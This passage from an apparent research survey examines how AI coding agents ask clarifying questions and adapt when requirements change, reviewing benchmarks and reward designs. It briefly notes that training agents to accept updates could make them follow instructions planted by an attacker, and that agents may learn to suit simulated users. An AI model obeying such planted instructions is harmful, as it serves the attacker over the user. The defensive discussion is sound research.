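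The published records cover 24 changed runs by GPT-5.6 Sol, of which 20 failed under the strict rule. In nine of those 20, the code passed the checks on the task itself and failed on something else. Some of these failures were serious, such as the deleted function in Django. In a second Fluentd run, the program accepted acknowledgements meant for a process that no longer existed. Other failures would matter less to most users. One agent placed an item where a reviewer wanted it but failed because it also edited a test file, an edit many programmers would welcome. The 25% figure is a fair estimate of how often Astra did everything right, but it understates how often its code would have been usable.

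Scripted changes also differ from real ones in ways that make revision harder in some studies and easier in others. In SWE-Shift, a change can appear unannounced in the middle of the work, whereas a colleague would normally have mentioned it. Revision is easier in InterruptBench and the study of reasoning models because their updates restore a known original task, so each one is necessary, precise and complete. Ignoring an update is always wrong in these two studies, so an agent that overreacts to every passing remark would not score lower for it.

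SWE-Shift's 120 scenarios are also less varied than their number suggests, because they share 23 starting points and each run contains only one change. *DynaWeave* (2026) describes a way to widen the range by automatically deriving plausible events, and rules for checking them, from existing tasks in several fields. It also mentions ClawMark, a benchmark in which outside updates arrive over several simulated days. Huang and colleagues describe another benchmark, SWE-Together, which reconstructs tasks from real sessions between programmers and agents.

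Real sessions are valuable because people rarely describe a change in full. The head of finance might only write, "Can we make this more about products?" She could mean replacing the regional slide, adding one next to it, or changing the emphasis of the text. Even an agent that registers the message can't tell from it which slides are out of date, and the simplest way to find out may be to ask her before deleting any.

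## Training agents to ask and adapt

The rewards used to train an agent partly determine whether it checks with the head of finance before deleting slides. Several research groups have trained models to ask questions, mostly with reinforcement learning, and their results show that the reward greatly affects how useful the questions are.

### Why ordinary training may discourage questions

Companies train chat models partly on human preferences. Raters compare two replies to the same request, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), Zhang, Knox and Choi conjectured that models answer too soon because raters don't see the rest of the conversation. For example, a rater might compare "Which report do you mean?" with six finished slides. The slides look more helpful because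 the rater doesn't see the user's answer or the better slides that might follow it. The paper's remedy was to simulate the next turns of the conversation and judge each reply by where it led.

Reinforcement learning on coding problems may have a similar effect. When the instructions are complete, a question can't improve the model's chances of passing the tests, and it uses up some of the allowed steps. GRPO, a common algorithm, has the model attempt each task several times and trains it to favor the attempts that scored above the group's average. If no attempt contains a question, the model can't learn that asking would have helped, so a model that rarely asks is likely to stay that way.

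In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about financial tables. About 16% of the questions were ambiguous. When the reward depended only on the final answer, the model asked for clarification on 8.7% of the ambiguous questions and 3.5% of the clear ones. It had asked for none at the start of this stage of training, so this reward increased clarification only slightly.

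An earlier stage, in which the model imitated about 1,300 example conversations, may have done more damage. Before that stage, when a prompt let it choose between asking and answering, the model asked on 33% of ambiguous questions and 41% of clear ones. Afterwards it never asked, even though the examples contained clarifying questions. The two tests may have used different prompts, so imitation may not be the only cause.

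Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had the opposite problem in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*. They trained an agent on vague requests and gave it a simulated user to consult. In an early version with no rewards or penalties for questions, the agent asked an average of 4.65 questions per task, and only about half were good. So rewarding success doesn't always discourage questions. It probably does so mainly when the training tasks are fully specified or nobody is available to answer. Neither experiment examined how companies train their leading models, so the claim that standard training suppresses questions is still an inference.

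### Charging for the user's effort

Sun and colleagues call their method PPP, for productivity, proactivity and personalisation. They used a language model to shorten SWE-bench problem reports from an average of 194 words to 11, and also to shorten research questions that an agent answers by searching documents. GPT-5 nano played the user, with access to the full request and one of 20 preferences about how the agent should ask. For example, one user answers only multiple-choice questions, another answers only at the beginning, and another wants no questions. The agent was trained with 12 of the preferences and was exposed to the other eight only in testing.

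The reward for a run is a sum:

reward = task score + effort term + preference term

The effort term depends on how hard each question is to answer, as judged by the simulated user. A low-effort question asks for something the full request already contains, such as which of the two quarterly reports the head of finance wants. A medium-effort question makes her think before replying that she doesn't know. A high-effort question would require her to do extra work, such as searching the ledger herself. The agent gains 0.05 if all its questions are low-effort, and loses 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one.

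The preference term adds 0.05 if the agent fully respects the user's preference and subtracts a penalty if it doesn't. The penalty is 0.1 for asking a long question when the user wants short ones, and 1 for asking any question when the user wants none.

In the ask-or-proceed rule, *c* is the burden of an interruption. PPP measures this burden in the same units as success, so the penalty for one high-effort question is half the penalty for failing the task completely. Low-effort questions carry no penalty, however many the agent asks, unless the user's preference limits them. The reward therefore doesn't count the time the head of finance loses by stepping out of her meeting. The published formula also limits each run's total to between 0 and 1, so a perfect run gains nothing from the bonuses, and a run that fails completely loses nothing by asking bad questions.

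Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open model with 36 billion parameters. To save computation, they trained it on software tasks only to find the functions that needed changing, not to repair them. The table gives results on vague requests. "Easy" is the share of runs that required little effort from the user. A run doesn't count as easy if the agent gave a wrong answer without asking. "Preference" is the share of runs respecting the user's preference, among those in which the agent asked questions.

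| Model | Software: task | Software: easy | Software: preference | Research: task | Research: easy | Research: preference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 36.6 | 13.0 | 22.5 | 43.2 | 71.4 | 40.4 |
| Seed-OSS-36B before training | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 | 18.2 | 37.6 | 64.8 | 45.3 |
| Trained with PPP | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 | 26.6 | 47.7 | 76.9 | 62.0 |
| Trained without effort term | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 | 23.0 | 44.8 | 77.2 | 55.1 |
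| Trained without preference term | 55.5 | 87.2 | 47.3 | 26.6 | 47.4 | 55.5 | 53.2 |
| Trained on task score only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 | 25.5 | 39.6 | 48.2 | 45.0 |

The paper's abstract reports an average gain of 16.7 points over strong baselines, including GPT-5. In the table, 16.7 points is the gain over the same model before training, and the lead over GPT-5 is 21.6 points. Very little of that lead comes from doing the tasks better. The trained model scored 0.4 points higher than GPT-5 on the software task and 4.1 higher on research, but 76 points higher on respecting software users' preferences. Some of those preferences are odd, such as wanting questions in capital letters or with a joke in them, and GPT-5 had not been trained to follow them.

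The effort and preference terms also did little for task success and mostly made the agent easier to work with. An agent trained on the task score alone scored 56.8 on software, slightly more than with full PPP, and 25.5 on research, slightly less.

PPP training raised the model's ask rate on vague software requests from 50% to 100%, while its ask rate on precise requests stayed low. Medium-effort questions became more common at first and then declined, so the agent apparently learned to ask more questions first and better ones later. However, the penalties for bad questions also reduced the number of good ones. The agent asked 2.39 good questions per task in the early version without penalties, compared with 1.02 when Sun and colleagues used both penalties and bonuses.

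The skill partly carried over from finding functions to repairing them. On 100 vague SWE-bench reports, the agent's success rate rose from 29% to about 36%, and it asked 1.8 questions per task instead of 0.1. On the original, precise reports, its success rate fell from 55.8% to about 53%, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

Sun and colleagues then recruited 33 people with programming experience to work with GPT-5, the original model or the trained one. The trained model averaged an overall rating of 3.75, close to GPT-5's 3.79 and above the original model's 3.45. It resolved 71% of the problems, compared with 70% for the original and 85% for GPT-5. Since the trained and original models solved about as many problems, people seem to have preferred the trained one for how it worked with them. The size of the study is unclear, because the paper describes one task per participant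 but also counts 300 evaluation tasks.

### Rewarding a question for what the reply adds

PPP's effort term depends on how easily the user can answer, so it doesn't distinguish a crucial question from a trivial one. Li, Wu and Meng's method, CIGAsk, rewards a question according to how much the reply helps. In one of their examples, a table lists a company's tax losses for 2018 and 2019. The user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount" but means the 2019 figure, 73,260. GPT-4o simulates the user and knows which year is meant.

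A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer twice, once from the conversation with the user's reply and once from the same conversation without it. The information gain is the difference between the logarithms:

gain = ln P(correct answer, with the reply) − ln P(correct answer, without the reply)

The researchers limit the gain to between −0.5 and 2, then multiply it by 0.3. A second reward teaches the model when to ask, using labels that mark each question in the training data as ambiguous or clear. The model earns 0.3 if it asks for clarification when a question is ambiguous and loses 0.3 if it doesn't. If the question is clear, it loses 0.3 for asking and gets nothing for answering directly. The final answer earns up to 1 point, depending on how closely its words match those of the correct answer.

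Suppose the frozen copy gives the correct figure a 20% probability without a reply and 80% after the user replies "2019". The gain is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39, which earns 0.3 × 1.39 ≈ 0.42. The next table compares this with other actions the model might take.

| Model's behaviour | Final answer | Information gain | When to ask | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which period, then answers correctly | 1 | 0.42 | 0.3 | 1.72 |
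| Asks for "more context", learns nothing, answers wrongly | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Guesses correctly | 1 | – | −0.3 | 0.70 |
| Guesses wrongly | 0 | – | −0.3 | −0.30 |

If the model guesses between the two years at random, it earns 0.20 on average, which is less than it earns by asking a useless question and then getting the answer wrong. The reward for when to ask therefore pays for any question about an ambiguous request, and the information gain is needed to favour the good ones. (The totals only show relative sizes, because the algorithm rescales the information gain separately and applies it to the question that produced it.)

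Ignoring any effect on the answer, the reward for deciding when to ask favours asking if the request has more than a one in three chance of being ambiguous. If that chance is *p*, the average reward is 0.3*p* − 0.3(1 − *p*) for asking and −0.3*p* for not asking, and the two are equal when *p* is one third. This threshold is the same whether the ambiguity concerns a chart's colour or the deletion of a database, whereas the ask-or-proceed rule lowers the threshold as the possible damage grows.

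The table shows the effect of removing each reward. The answer score again measures how closely the words match, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Rewards used besides the final answer | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Information gain only | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| When to ask only | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

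The reward for when to ask accounts for most of the rise in asking. Without it, the model also tended to spoil its questions, for example by answering them before the user could. The information gain improved the answers that followed a question. It also came with more unnecessary questions, which add up because clear requests are much more common than ambiguous ones. If 160 of 1,000 requests were ambiguous, the fully trained model would ask about roughly 140 of them and 218 of the clear ones, so about three in five of its questions would be unnecessary. The same training worked much better on another model, Gemma-2-9B, which asked about 81% of ambiguous requests and 3% of clear ones.

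Li and colleagues ran each version only once, and the results are sensitive to the settings. When they changed the size of the reward for when to ask from 0.3 to 0.1 or 0.5, the answer score fell to about 0.70. Removing the information gain completely lowered the score less, so each part's contribution is uncertain. The tasks are also single questions with short answers, and the model can ask at most three times. A task such as writing a quarterly report has no single correct answer whose probability a frozen model could calculate.

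### Scoring questions without doing the work

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B, a small open model, to write questions about incomplete software issues before a separate agent begins the repair. The model first imitated 3,000 examples and then practised on 1,000 issues with reinforcement learning. The most direct reward would be whether the agent eventually succeeds, but measuring that requires a full attempt at a long task for every set of questions the model tries, so the researchers scored the questions instead.

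A judging model scores each set of questions in four stages, in this order:

1. Non-redundancy is the share of questions that the issue doesn't already answer.
2. Diversity is the share that don't repeat one another or reuse a template from other issues.
3. Answerability is the share that the complete version of the issue can answer.
4. Relevance is the average importance of the information requested, using the weights from the team's analysis of what agents need most.

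The reward is the average of the four scores. If a set fails a stage, it earns nothing and the judge skips the remaining stages. The order matters because a model could otherwise earn a high answerability score by asking for facts it already has. For example, if an issue includes the exit code of a failed build, a question about that code is easy to answer but useless.

The researchers tested the trained model on 250 issues from projects it had not seen in training. A simulated user used the complete issue to answer the questions, and the same coding agent then attempted every repair.

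| Source of the questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue | Answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | – | – |
| Small model, imitation only | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38.2% |
| Small model, no answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34.1% |
| Small model, no relevance reward | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39.0% |
| Small model, full reward | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37.3% |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 33.9% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 36.9% |
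| Complete issue, no questions | 41.6% | – | – |

The trained model recovered three quarters of the success lost to missing information. It performed about as well as GPT-5, with a difference of only three issues, and asked about 40% fewer questions. Its questions were no easier to answer than GPT-5's, but a larger share concerned the information that agents need most. About 26% were requests for details of the error, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. On an issue about unwanted spaces in PDF files, the trained model asked for screenshots, an example that reproduced the fault and the software versions. GPT-5 asked the user to distinguish explicit spaces from "TeX glue", a detail of the typesetting system that most people reporting a fault wouldn't know.

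In Vijayvargiya and colleagues' experiment, removing the answerability reward lowered the agent's success rate to 24.4% but reduced the share of answerable questions by only three percentage points. They conclude that unanswerable questions harm the repair by cluttering the agent's context, which is doubtful given how little that share changed. The number of useful answers doesn't explain the low success rate either, because the version without the relevance reward also received about 0.85 per issue and succeeded 32.0% of the time. The difference between the two versions must come from which answers they received, some other effect of the questions, or chance.

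The small model did worse than GPT-5 at detecting gaps that require a deep understanding of the code. It also asks all its questions before the repair begins, so it can't ask about a conflict that the coding agent finds later.

*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) also rewards a model for its questions rather than directly for completing the task. The model trains on conversations about tasks such as booking restaurants. One part of the reward depends on whether the model puts its reasoning and its question in the correct format, and the other on a judging model's rating of the question's relevance, clarity and specificity. Success on the MultiWOZ booking benchmark still rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4's 44.1%. However, the researchers built the training conversations from MultiWOZ dialogues, so the trained model had practised on very similar material and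 Claude may not have.

An agent also has to recognise when it has enough information to stop asking questions. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) teaches this with pairs of nearly identical conversations between a simulated doctor and patient. In one conversation, the last answer raises the chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 50%, so the doctor should stop. In the other, the researchers replace the last exchange with a less useful one that leaves the chance below 30%, so the doctor should continue. The conversations are equally long, so the model can't learn to stop just because it has asked many questions. GPT-4o writes an explanation for each decision, and the model learns to produce both. Liu and colleagues report more efficient questioning and better diagnoses than with other ways of training on examples.

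### Training in one field and testing in another

If asking is a general skill, training it on one kind of work should improve it on another. Trinh and colleagues tested this with HiL-Bench, whose tasks contain several gaps that an agent can discover only while working. They trained Qwen3 32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on database tasks and, in a separate run, on software tasks. Each run used 120 tasks, and they kept another 30 from each field for testing.

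The aim was a higher Ask-F1, the measure that combines the share of gaps found with the share of relevant questions. Since Ask-F1 gives only one score at the end of a run, the researchers used a stand-in that gives feedback on each question:

reward = 0.3 × relevant questions − 0.1 × irrelevant or repeated questions + share of gaps found

For a quarterly report with four gaps, an agent that asks three relevant questions and no others earns a reward of 0.9 + 0.75 = 1.65. If it then asks five irrelevant questions before finding the fourth gap, its reward rises slightly, to 1.2 − 0.5 + 1 = 1.70, but its Ask-F1 falls from 86% to 62%. The reward therefore penalizes irrelevant questions much less than Ask-F1, the measure it replaces.

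The trained models still improved on both parts of Ask-F1 in their own field. They also passed more tasks, although they weren't rewarded for passing. The model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on software tasks, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller than those in the field of training. Trinh and colleagues show the gains in a chart without giving numbers.

They conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve, rather than rules specific to databases or code. The transfer between the two fields rules out some narrow explanations, such as a habit of asking about column names. But every HiL-Bench task contains three to five gaps, written by human experts to the same criteria, and both fields use the same question tool and simulated user. A model could improve in both fields by learning to always ask a few specific questions. Including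 tasks with no gaps in the test would show whether it had also learned when not to ask.

The other training experiments provide some of that evidence. The PPP agent rarely asked about precise requests. CIGAsk's model, trained on financial tables, asked for clarification on only 5.6% and 9.4% of the questions in two general-knowledge benchmarks. The published examples are sensible. For instance, when a user asked who had won the Oscar for best director "this month", the model asked which year. Together with HiL-Bench's result, this makes it likely that some of the skill transfers, at least between tasks with clear gaps and a user who can fill them.

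HiL-Bench's experiment covers one model of moderate size and 30 test tasks per field, so each task changes a field's pass rate by more than three percentage points. It can't show that a frontier model would gain as much, or that the skill would persist through a task lasting several days. It also doesn't compare training with a better prompt or with a separate agent that looks for gaps, which helped in *Ask or Assume?* without any training.

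### Training for changes midway

None of these experiments trains an agent on requirements that change during the work. In PPP, CIGAsk, HiL-Bench and *Asking What Matters*, the user's full request stays the same throughout and the agent only has to uncover it, so a correct answer stays correct. An agent trained only this way has no reason to check whether an old answer still holds, and may learn to treat every answer as permanent. Its training would not have included a change like the head of finance's switch from regions to products.

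The techniques could be adapted to teach agents to handle changing requirements. CaRT's pairs of conversations resemble the pairs of runs in SWE-Shift, which continue from the same saved point with and without a change. A model could be trained on both runs, with a reward for revising its work when the requirements change and leaving it alone when they don't. Training only on the changed runs could teach it to redo finished work after any passing remark. The reward would also have to depend on keeping work that should survive the change, such as the footnote that the head of finance typed on the first slide, because an agent could otherwise satisfy the new requirements by starting again.

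Rewarding models for accepting updates might also make them more likely to follow instructions planted by an attacker. The training would therefore need to include false updates from people with no authority over the task.

### How closely simulated users match real ones

All of these methods except the medical and mathematical training in CaRT rely on a simulated user or judge to decide which questions to reward. An agent can therefore learn to suit the simulation instead of real people.

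In simulation, PPP's trained agent almost never asked high-effort questions, but in the user study it asked more low-effort and more high-effort questions than the other two models. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to a gap between simulated and real effort. Their simulation counts a question as low-effort if the full request contains the answer, but a person may have to reread the request, work out what the question means or look something up. Participants said the number of questions was about right in 79% of cases, but some complained that the questions were too many or too generic, and that the agent went in circles when they couldn't supply a detail.

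The participants also knew more than most users, because they could see the full problem description and the developers' own fix. Someone who had only noticed a bug would find many of the same questions harder, so the study probably understates the difference between simulated and real effort.

Simulated users are also unusually cooperative. CIGAsk's user answers exactly what was asked in fewer than 20 words, and asks the model to be more specific when its question is vague. HiL-Bench's user gives a complete, correct answer to any question that matches a gap. Neither user forgets a requirement, misreads a question, replies late or changes its mind while answering. An agent trained with such users gets no practice at checking whether an answer makes sense.

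Li and colleagues tested whether a better simulator produces a better assistant. They repeated CIGAsk's training with two smaller models in place of GPT-4o.

| Simulated user | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.795 | 87.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.783 | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 0.677 | 46.2% |

The smallest simulator often gave false answers. In a check of eight ambiguous cases, the 7-billion-parameter model's reply matched the user's intention every time, while the 3-billion-parameter model's matched only once. When asked which period the user meant, the smaller model replied "Fiscal Year 2019", but the right answer was the first to the second quarter. A good question then produced little or no information gain, so the assistant had less reason to ask. Once the simulator was accurate, replacing it with a more powerful model made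 almost no difference. The paper doesn't make clear whether the same simulator also answered questions in the final test, so part of the drop with the smallest simulator may not reflect worse training.

Sun and colleagues tested the same trained agent with five different models as the simulated user. The software task score stayed between 54.7 and 58.1, so the agent hadn't merely adapted to GPT-5 nano. But the share of easy runs ranged from 75% to 89%, and the preference score from 83% to 96%. The simulated user also makes most of the judgements behind these two measures, so the ranges partly reflect differences in how the models rate the same behaviour. This makes scores for how pleasant an agent is to work with less dependable than scores for whether it did the job.

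These tests vary how capable the simulator is, but a more capable simulator isn't necessarily more realistic. GPT-4o, for example, may state the user's intention accurately without behaving like a busy head of finance. Researchers could test whether realism matters by training one agent with simulated users who cooperate and another with ones who forget, hesitate and change their minds, then having real people use both agents for their own work.

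## Whether these abilities rise with general capability

When instructions are incomplete or change midway, models fail some share of the tasks they could otherwise complete. If general improvements in models also make them better at asking and adapting, that share should be smaller for stronger models, and special training in these skills would matter less. If targeted training is necessary, the share should stay about the same as models get better at fully specified tasks. If prompts and harnesses matter most, models should differ less once each has a good setup. More than one of these explanations can be partly right.

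### Higher scores and smaller losses

An agent can succeed on more incomplete requests without getting better at working out what they leave unsaid. Suppose an agent produces good board slides 40% of the time when given full instructions, and works out what the head of finance left unsaid half the time. If the two are independent, it succeeds on 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of her incomplete requests. A newer agent that produces good slides 80% of the time with full instructions, but is no better at working out what she left unsaid, succeeds on 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

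A higher score on incomplete tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent handles gaps better. Subtracting that score from the score on complete tasks is also misleading, because the loss grows from 20 points to 40 and makes the newer agent look worse. Dividing the incomplete-task score by the complete-task score gives 50% for both agents, which correctly shows no change. For tasks that change midway, the corresponding ratio is retention, the share of tasks an agent solves in their unchanged form that it also solves when they change.

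### Retention in 17 systems

SWE-Shift continues each run from the same saved point with and without a change, which allows this comparison across 17 systems. The table gives the success rates Huang and colleagues measured. Retention counts only pairs of runs in which both copies succeeded, so it is lower than the second column divided by the first.

| System | Success, unchanged | Success, changed | Retention |
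|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 24.8% | 30.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.0% | 18.3% | 26.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8% | 16.1% | 26.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.2% | 12.6% | 23.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | 12.1% | 25.1% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 29.4% | 10.3% | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 23.7% | 8.6% | 31.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20.5% | 8.0% | 34.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 19.8% | 6.0% | 29.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 19.5% | 6.8% | 25.2% |
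| MiniMax M2.7 | 19.5% | 5.9% | 27.8% |
| Devstral 2 | 19.4% | 5.3% | 22.1% |
| Agents-A1 | 14.6% | 5.7% | 29.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 13.2% | 5.4% | 30.5% |
| MiMo V2.5-Pro | 12.0% | 3.6% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11.2% | 1.2% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 10.7% | 4.1% | 15.0% |

Agents that succeed more often on unchanged tasks also tend to succeed more often after a change, with a correlation of about 0.97 across the 17 systems. GPT-6 Astra, for example, succeeded after a change three times as often as Kimi K2.6. The strongest agent is therefore still the best choice for someone whose requirements often change.

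Retention, the share of solved tasks that a system can still solve after a change, does not rise with general capability. Across all 17 systems, its correlation with success on unchanged tasks is about 0.3, and that comes from the three weakest systems, which retained little. Among the other 14, the correlation is about −0.2, so a system that solves five times as many unchanged tasks retains roughly the same share of them. If retention stayed near 30%, an agent that solved every unchanged task would succeed on only about 30% of the changed ones.

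Newer models from the same developer don't consistently retain more either. GPT-6 Astra retained more than GPT-5.6 Sol, and MiniMax M3 slightly more than M2.7, but Kimi K3 retained much less than Kimi K2.6.

Small differences in the last column mean little. Kimi K2.6 succeeded in roughly 220 of its 1,080 unchanged runs, so its retention would be uncertain by about six points either way if the runs were independent. Each scenario appears nine times, so the runs aren't independent and the uncertainty is probably larger. Kimi's lead over Astra could easily be chance, but chance is less likely to explain the absence of a clear rise across 14 systems.

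### How flat retention could hide progress

Retention counts only the tasks a system solved in their unchanged form, so a stronger system's retention also covers harder tasks. Suppose a test has 20 easy tasks and 40 hard ones. A weak agent solves only the easy tasks and still solves 6 of them after a change, so it retains 30%. A strong agent solves all 60 and still solves 10 easy and 8 hard ones after the change. That is 18 of 60, also 30%. On the 20 easy tasks, however, the strong agent retains 50% and the weak one 30%.

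A fair comparison would use only tasks that both systems solved when nothing changed. SWE-Shift's published retention rates pool each system's own successes, so they can't rule out this kind of progress. How much progress they could hide depends on whether changes are harder to adapt to in tasks that are harder to solve. That seems likely when an agent has to rework code, but less likely when it has to notice that a login session has expired. No system had a paired success on changes to tools and sessions, however well it solved the underlying tasks.

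Stronger systems may also be making progress on newly disclosed constraints. Most systems had no paired successes on them, and the two that did best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, are also the two strongest on unchanged tasks. This skill may therefore require some general capability.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of the models from those of their harnesses. Huang and colleagues ran the four closed models in their developers' own apps with a very high reasoning setting. They ran the open models on local servers, with each response limited to 4,096 tokens. This limit may have lowered the open models' success on unchanged tasks, and the results don't show how much it affected retention.

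### Rankings with complete and incomplete instructions

AM-Bench ran every model in every harness, so it better separates the effect of the model from the effect of the harness. The table shows each model's average success across four harnesses. The third column estimates how each model would have done if someone had answered its questions.

| Model | Complete instructions | Incomplete instructions | Incomplete, estimated with answers | Ask rate, incomplete |
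|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 17.0% | 26.5% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.5% | 13.6% | 18.4% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.9% | 24.8% | 35.5% | 15.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 68.9% | 23.7% | 32.4% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 19.5% | 30.1% | 18.2% |

The two GPT models led with complete instructions but came fourth and fifth with incomplete ones. The models ranked in the same order in Huang and colleagues' estimates as in the observed results for incomplete instructions, so the GPT models' low positions aren't simply the result of asking sensible questions that went unanswered.

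On AM-Bench's complete tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored only two points below GPT-5.6 Sol, so these tasks may be too easy to separate the best models. On SWE-Shift's harder unchanged tasks, Sol succeeded about twice as often as V4 Flash. Sol is therefore the more capable coding model, but it did worse than V4 Flash on AM-Bench's incomplete tasks. This is hard to explain if the ability to handle incomplete instructions simply follows from general capability. The bottom of the AM-Bench ranking is less reliable, because one harness pulled down DeepSeek V4 Pro's average. V4 Pro solved 35% of the complete tasks in the OpenClaw harness but between 69% and 81% in the other three.

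The models' order also depends on how the request is incomplete. When the context was missing, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 15% of tasks in at least one of three runs, compared with 58% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. When a constraint was ambiguous, Sol did better, with 49% to DeepSeek's 39%. Some of Sol's failures may also come from reasonable readings of a vague request. The estimates don't correct for this because they change only runs that contained a question.

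Results within the GPT family give more support to the idea that these abilities rise with general capability. Sol and Luna scored about one point apart with complete instructions, but eight points apart when their scores were estimated with answers to their questions. Sol asked questions nearly twice as often as Luna, and its questions covered more of the runs that could have succeeded with more information.

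### One model in different setups

Readiness to ask questions can vary more between harnesses for the same model than between models in the same harness. In AM-Bench, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked questions in 47% of incomplete runs in the NullClaw harness and 3% in OpenClaw. Answers would have added an estimated 27 percentage points to its success rate in NullClaw and less than half a point in OpenClaw. No two models' averages differ by nearly as much.

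Across all combinations of harness and model, the average ask rate varied more between harnesses (a standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points) than between models (3.9 points). Nearly all the variation between harnesses comes from NullClaw, where agents asked in 27% of runs, compared with 9% to 11% in the other harnesses. Without NullClaw, the standard deviation is 0.9 points between harnesses and 2.7 points between models. The result is evidence that a harness can change how often agents ask, but weaker evidence that harnesses usually do.

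GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, asked questions less often in NullClaw (11% of runs) than in OpenClaw (19%). Moving from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success on incomplete tasks by 8.6 points and lowered Sol's by 8.1. A harness that leads one model to ask useful questions may not do the same for another.

AM-Bench doesn't show which part of NullClaw produces the questions. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by changing mainly the agent's instructions. It replaces each of the 500 problem reports in SWE-bench Verified with a short opening request that omits key details. A Llama 3.3 model plays the user, with access to the full report and an assigned personality. It can answer questions but not run code. Every agent has the same tools, including one for messaging the user.

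King and Flanigan tested three setups. The first was the standard OpenHands agent. The second was the interactive version from *Ambig-SWE*, which prompts the agent to resolve unclear points with the user. In the third, their own, the agent works out what kind of problem it faces and lists the details it needs. For a bug, these might include the actual behaviour, the expected behaviour and the steps that reproduce the fault. The agent marks each missing detail as unknown, fills in the list by asking, and keeps it up to date as it works.

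| Model | Standard agent | Prompted to interact | With a list of needed details |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.5% | 54.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 34.3% | 54.2% | 58.8% |
| Devstral 2 Small | 26.8% | 42.2% | 38.6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder, 30 billion parameters | 23.2% | 25.4% | 32.3% |

With the standard agent, GPT-5 scored 13 points higher than GPT-5-mini and exchanged an average of 12 messages with the user per problem, compared with two for GPT-5-mini. The two models scored about the same in the other two setups. GPT-5 started conversations without much prompting, but GPT-5-mini could use a conversation about as well once instructed to have one. The setup can therefore partly make up for using a weaker model.

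Capability still mattered after the prompts changed. Both GPT models solved far more problems than the two small open models in every setup. GPT-5 did best on the harder engineering problems but fell behind GPT-5-mini on simpler ones, in some cases because it asked many unnecessary questions or didn't follow up on a missing detail. King and Flanigan conclude that models that code well don't always handle dialogue well. Their evidence that dialogue is a separate skill comes from comparing two related models from 2025, but the setup affected all four models.

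The list of needed details may also help agents plan, so better questions may not account for all of the gain. However, with each model, the agent sought information most often in the setup where it solved the most problems. *Ask or Assume?* also improved results without changing the model, by having a separate agent look for missing information.

### Stronger agents and fewer corrections

*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that stronger agents need less help to handle changing instructions. The researchers started from 11,260 recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents and kept those with a clear goal, a recoverable copy of the project and a result they could check. Only 109 sessions, about 1% of the total, became tasks.

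A new agent takes a different route from the one in the recording, so replaying the programmer's messages word for word would make little sense. Wu and colleagues instead used a simulated user with a summary of what the programmer wanted and what had prompted each message. After every agent turn, the simulated user stays silent unless the agent's work calls for a message. It can then ask a question, redirect the work, add a requirement or point to something the agent should check.

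Four people compared pairs of real and simulated sessions and mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of 312 judgements, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The simulated user gave every model about the same share of the original requests, so the agents faced similar tasks.

Seven models attempted each task twice in the same harness. A language model judged the finished code against a fixed list of weighted goals, and a run passed if it scored at least 0.85 out of 1. Another measure counts how often the user had to correct the agent:

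user correction = number of corrections + 0.2 × number of nudges

A correction states that the work is wrong, incomplete or off track, while a nudge only raises doubt. New requirements don't count, because every agent would need to be told about them.

| Model | Runs passed | User correction per run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.59 |
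| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% | 1.76 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40% | 2.17 |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.92. The relationship also holds when Wu and colleagues look only at harder tasks, or only at tasks where the user corrected something. In the same harness, Claude Opus 4.8 passed more runs and needed fewer corrections than Opus 4.6, as the capability explanation predicts. Whatever the cause, this is an improvement for programmers, because the better agent reaches a better result with less supervision.

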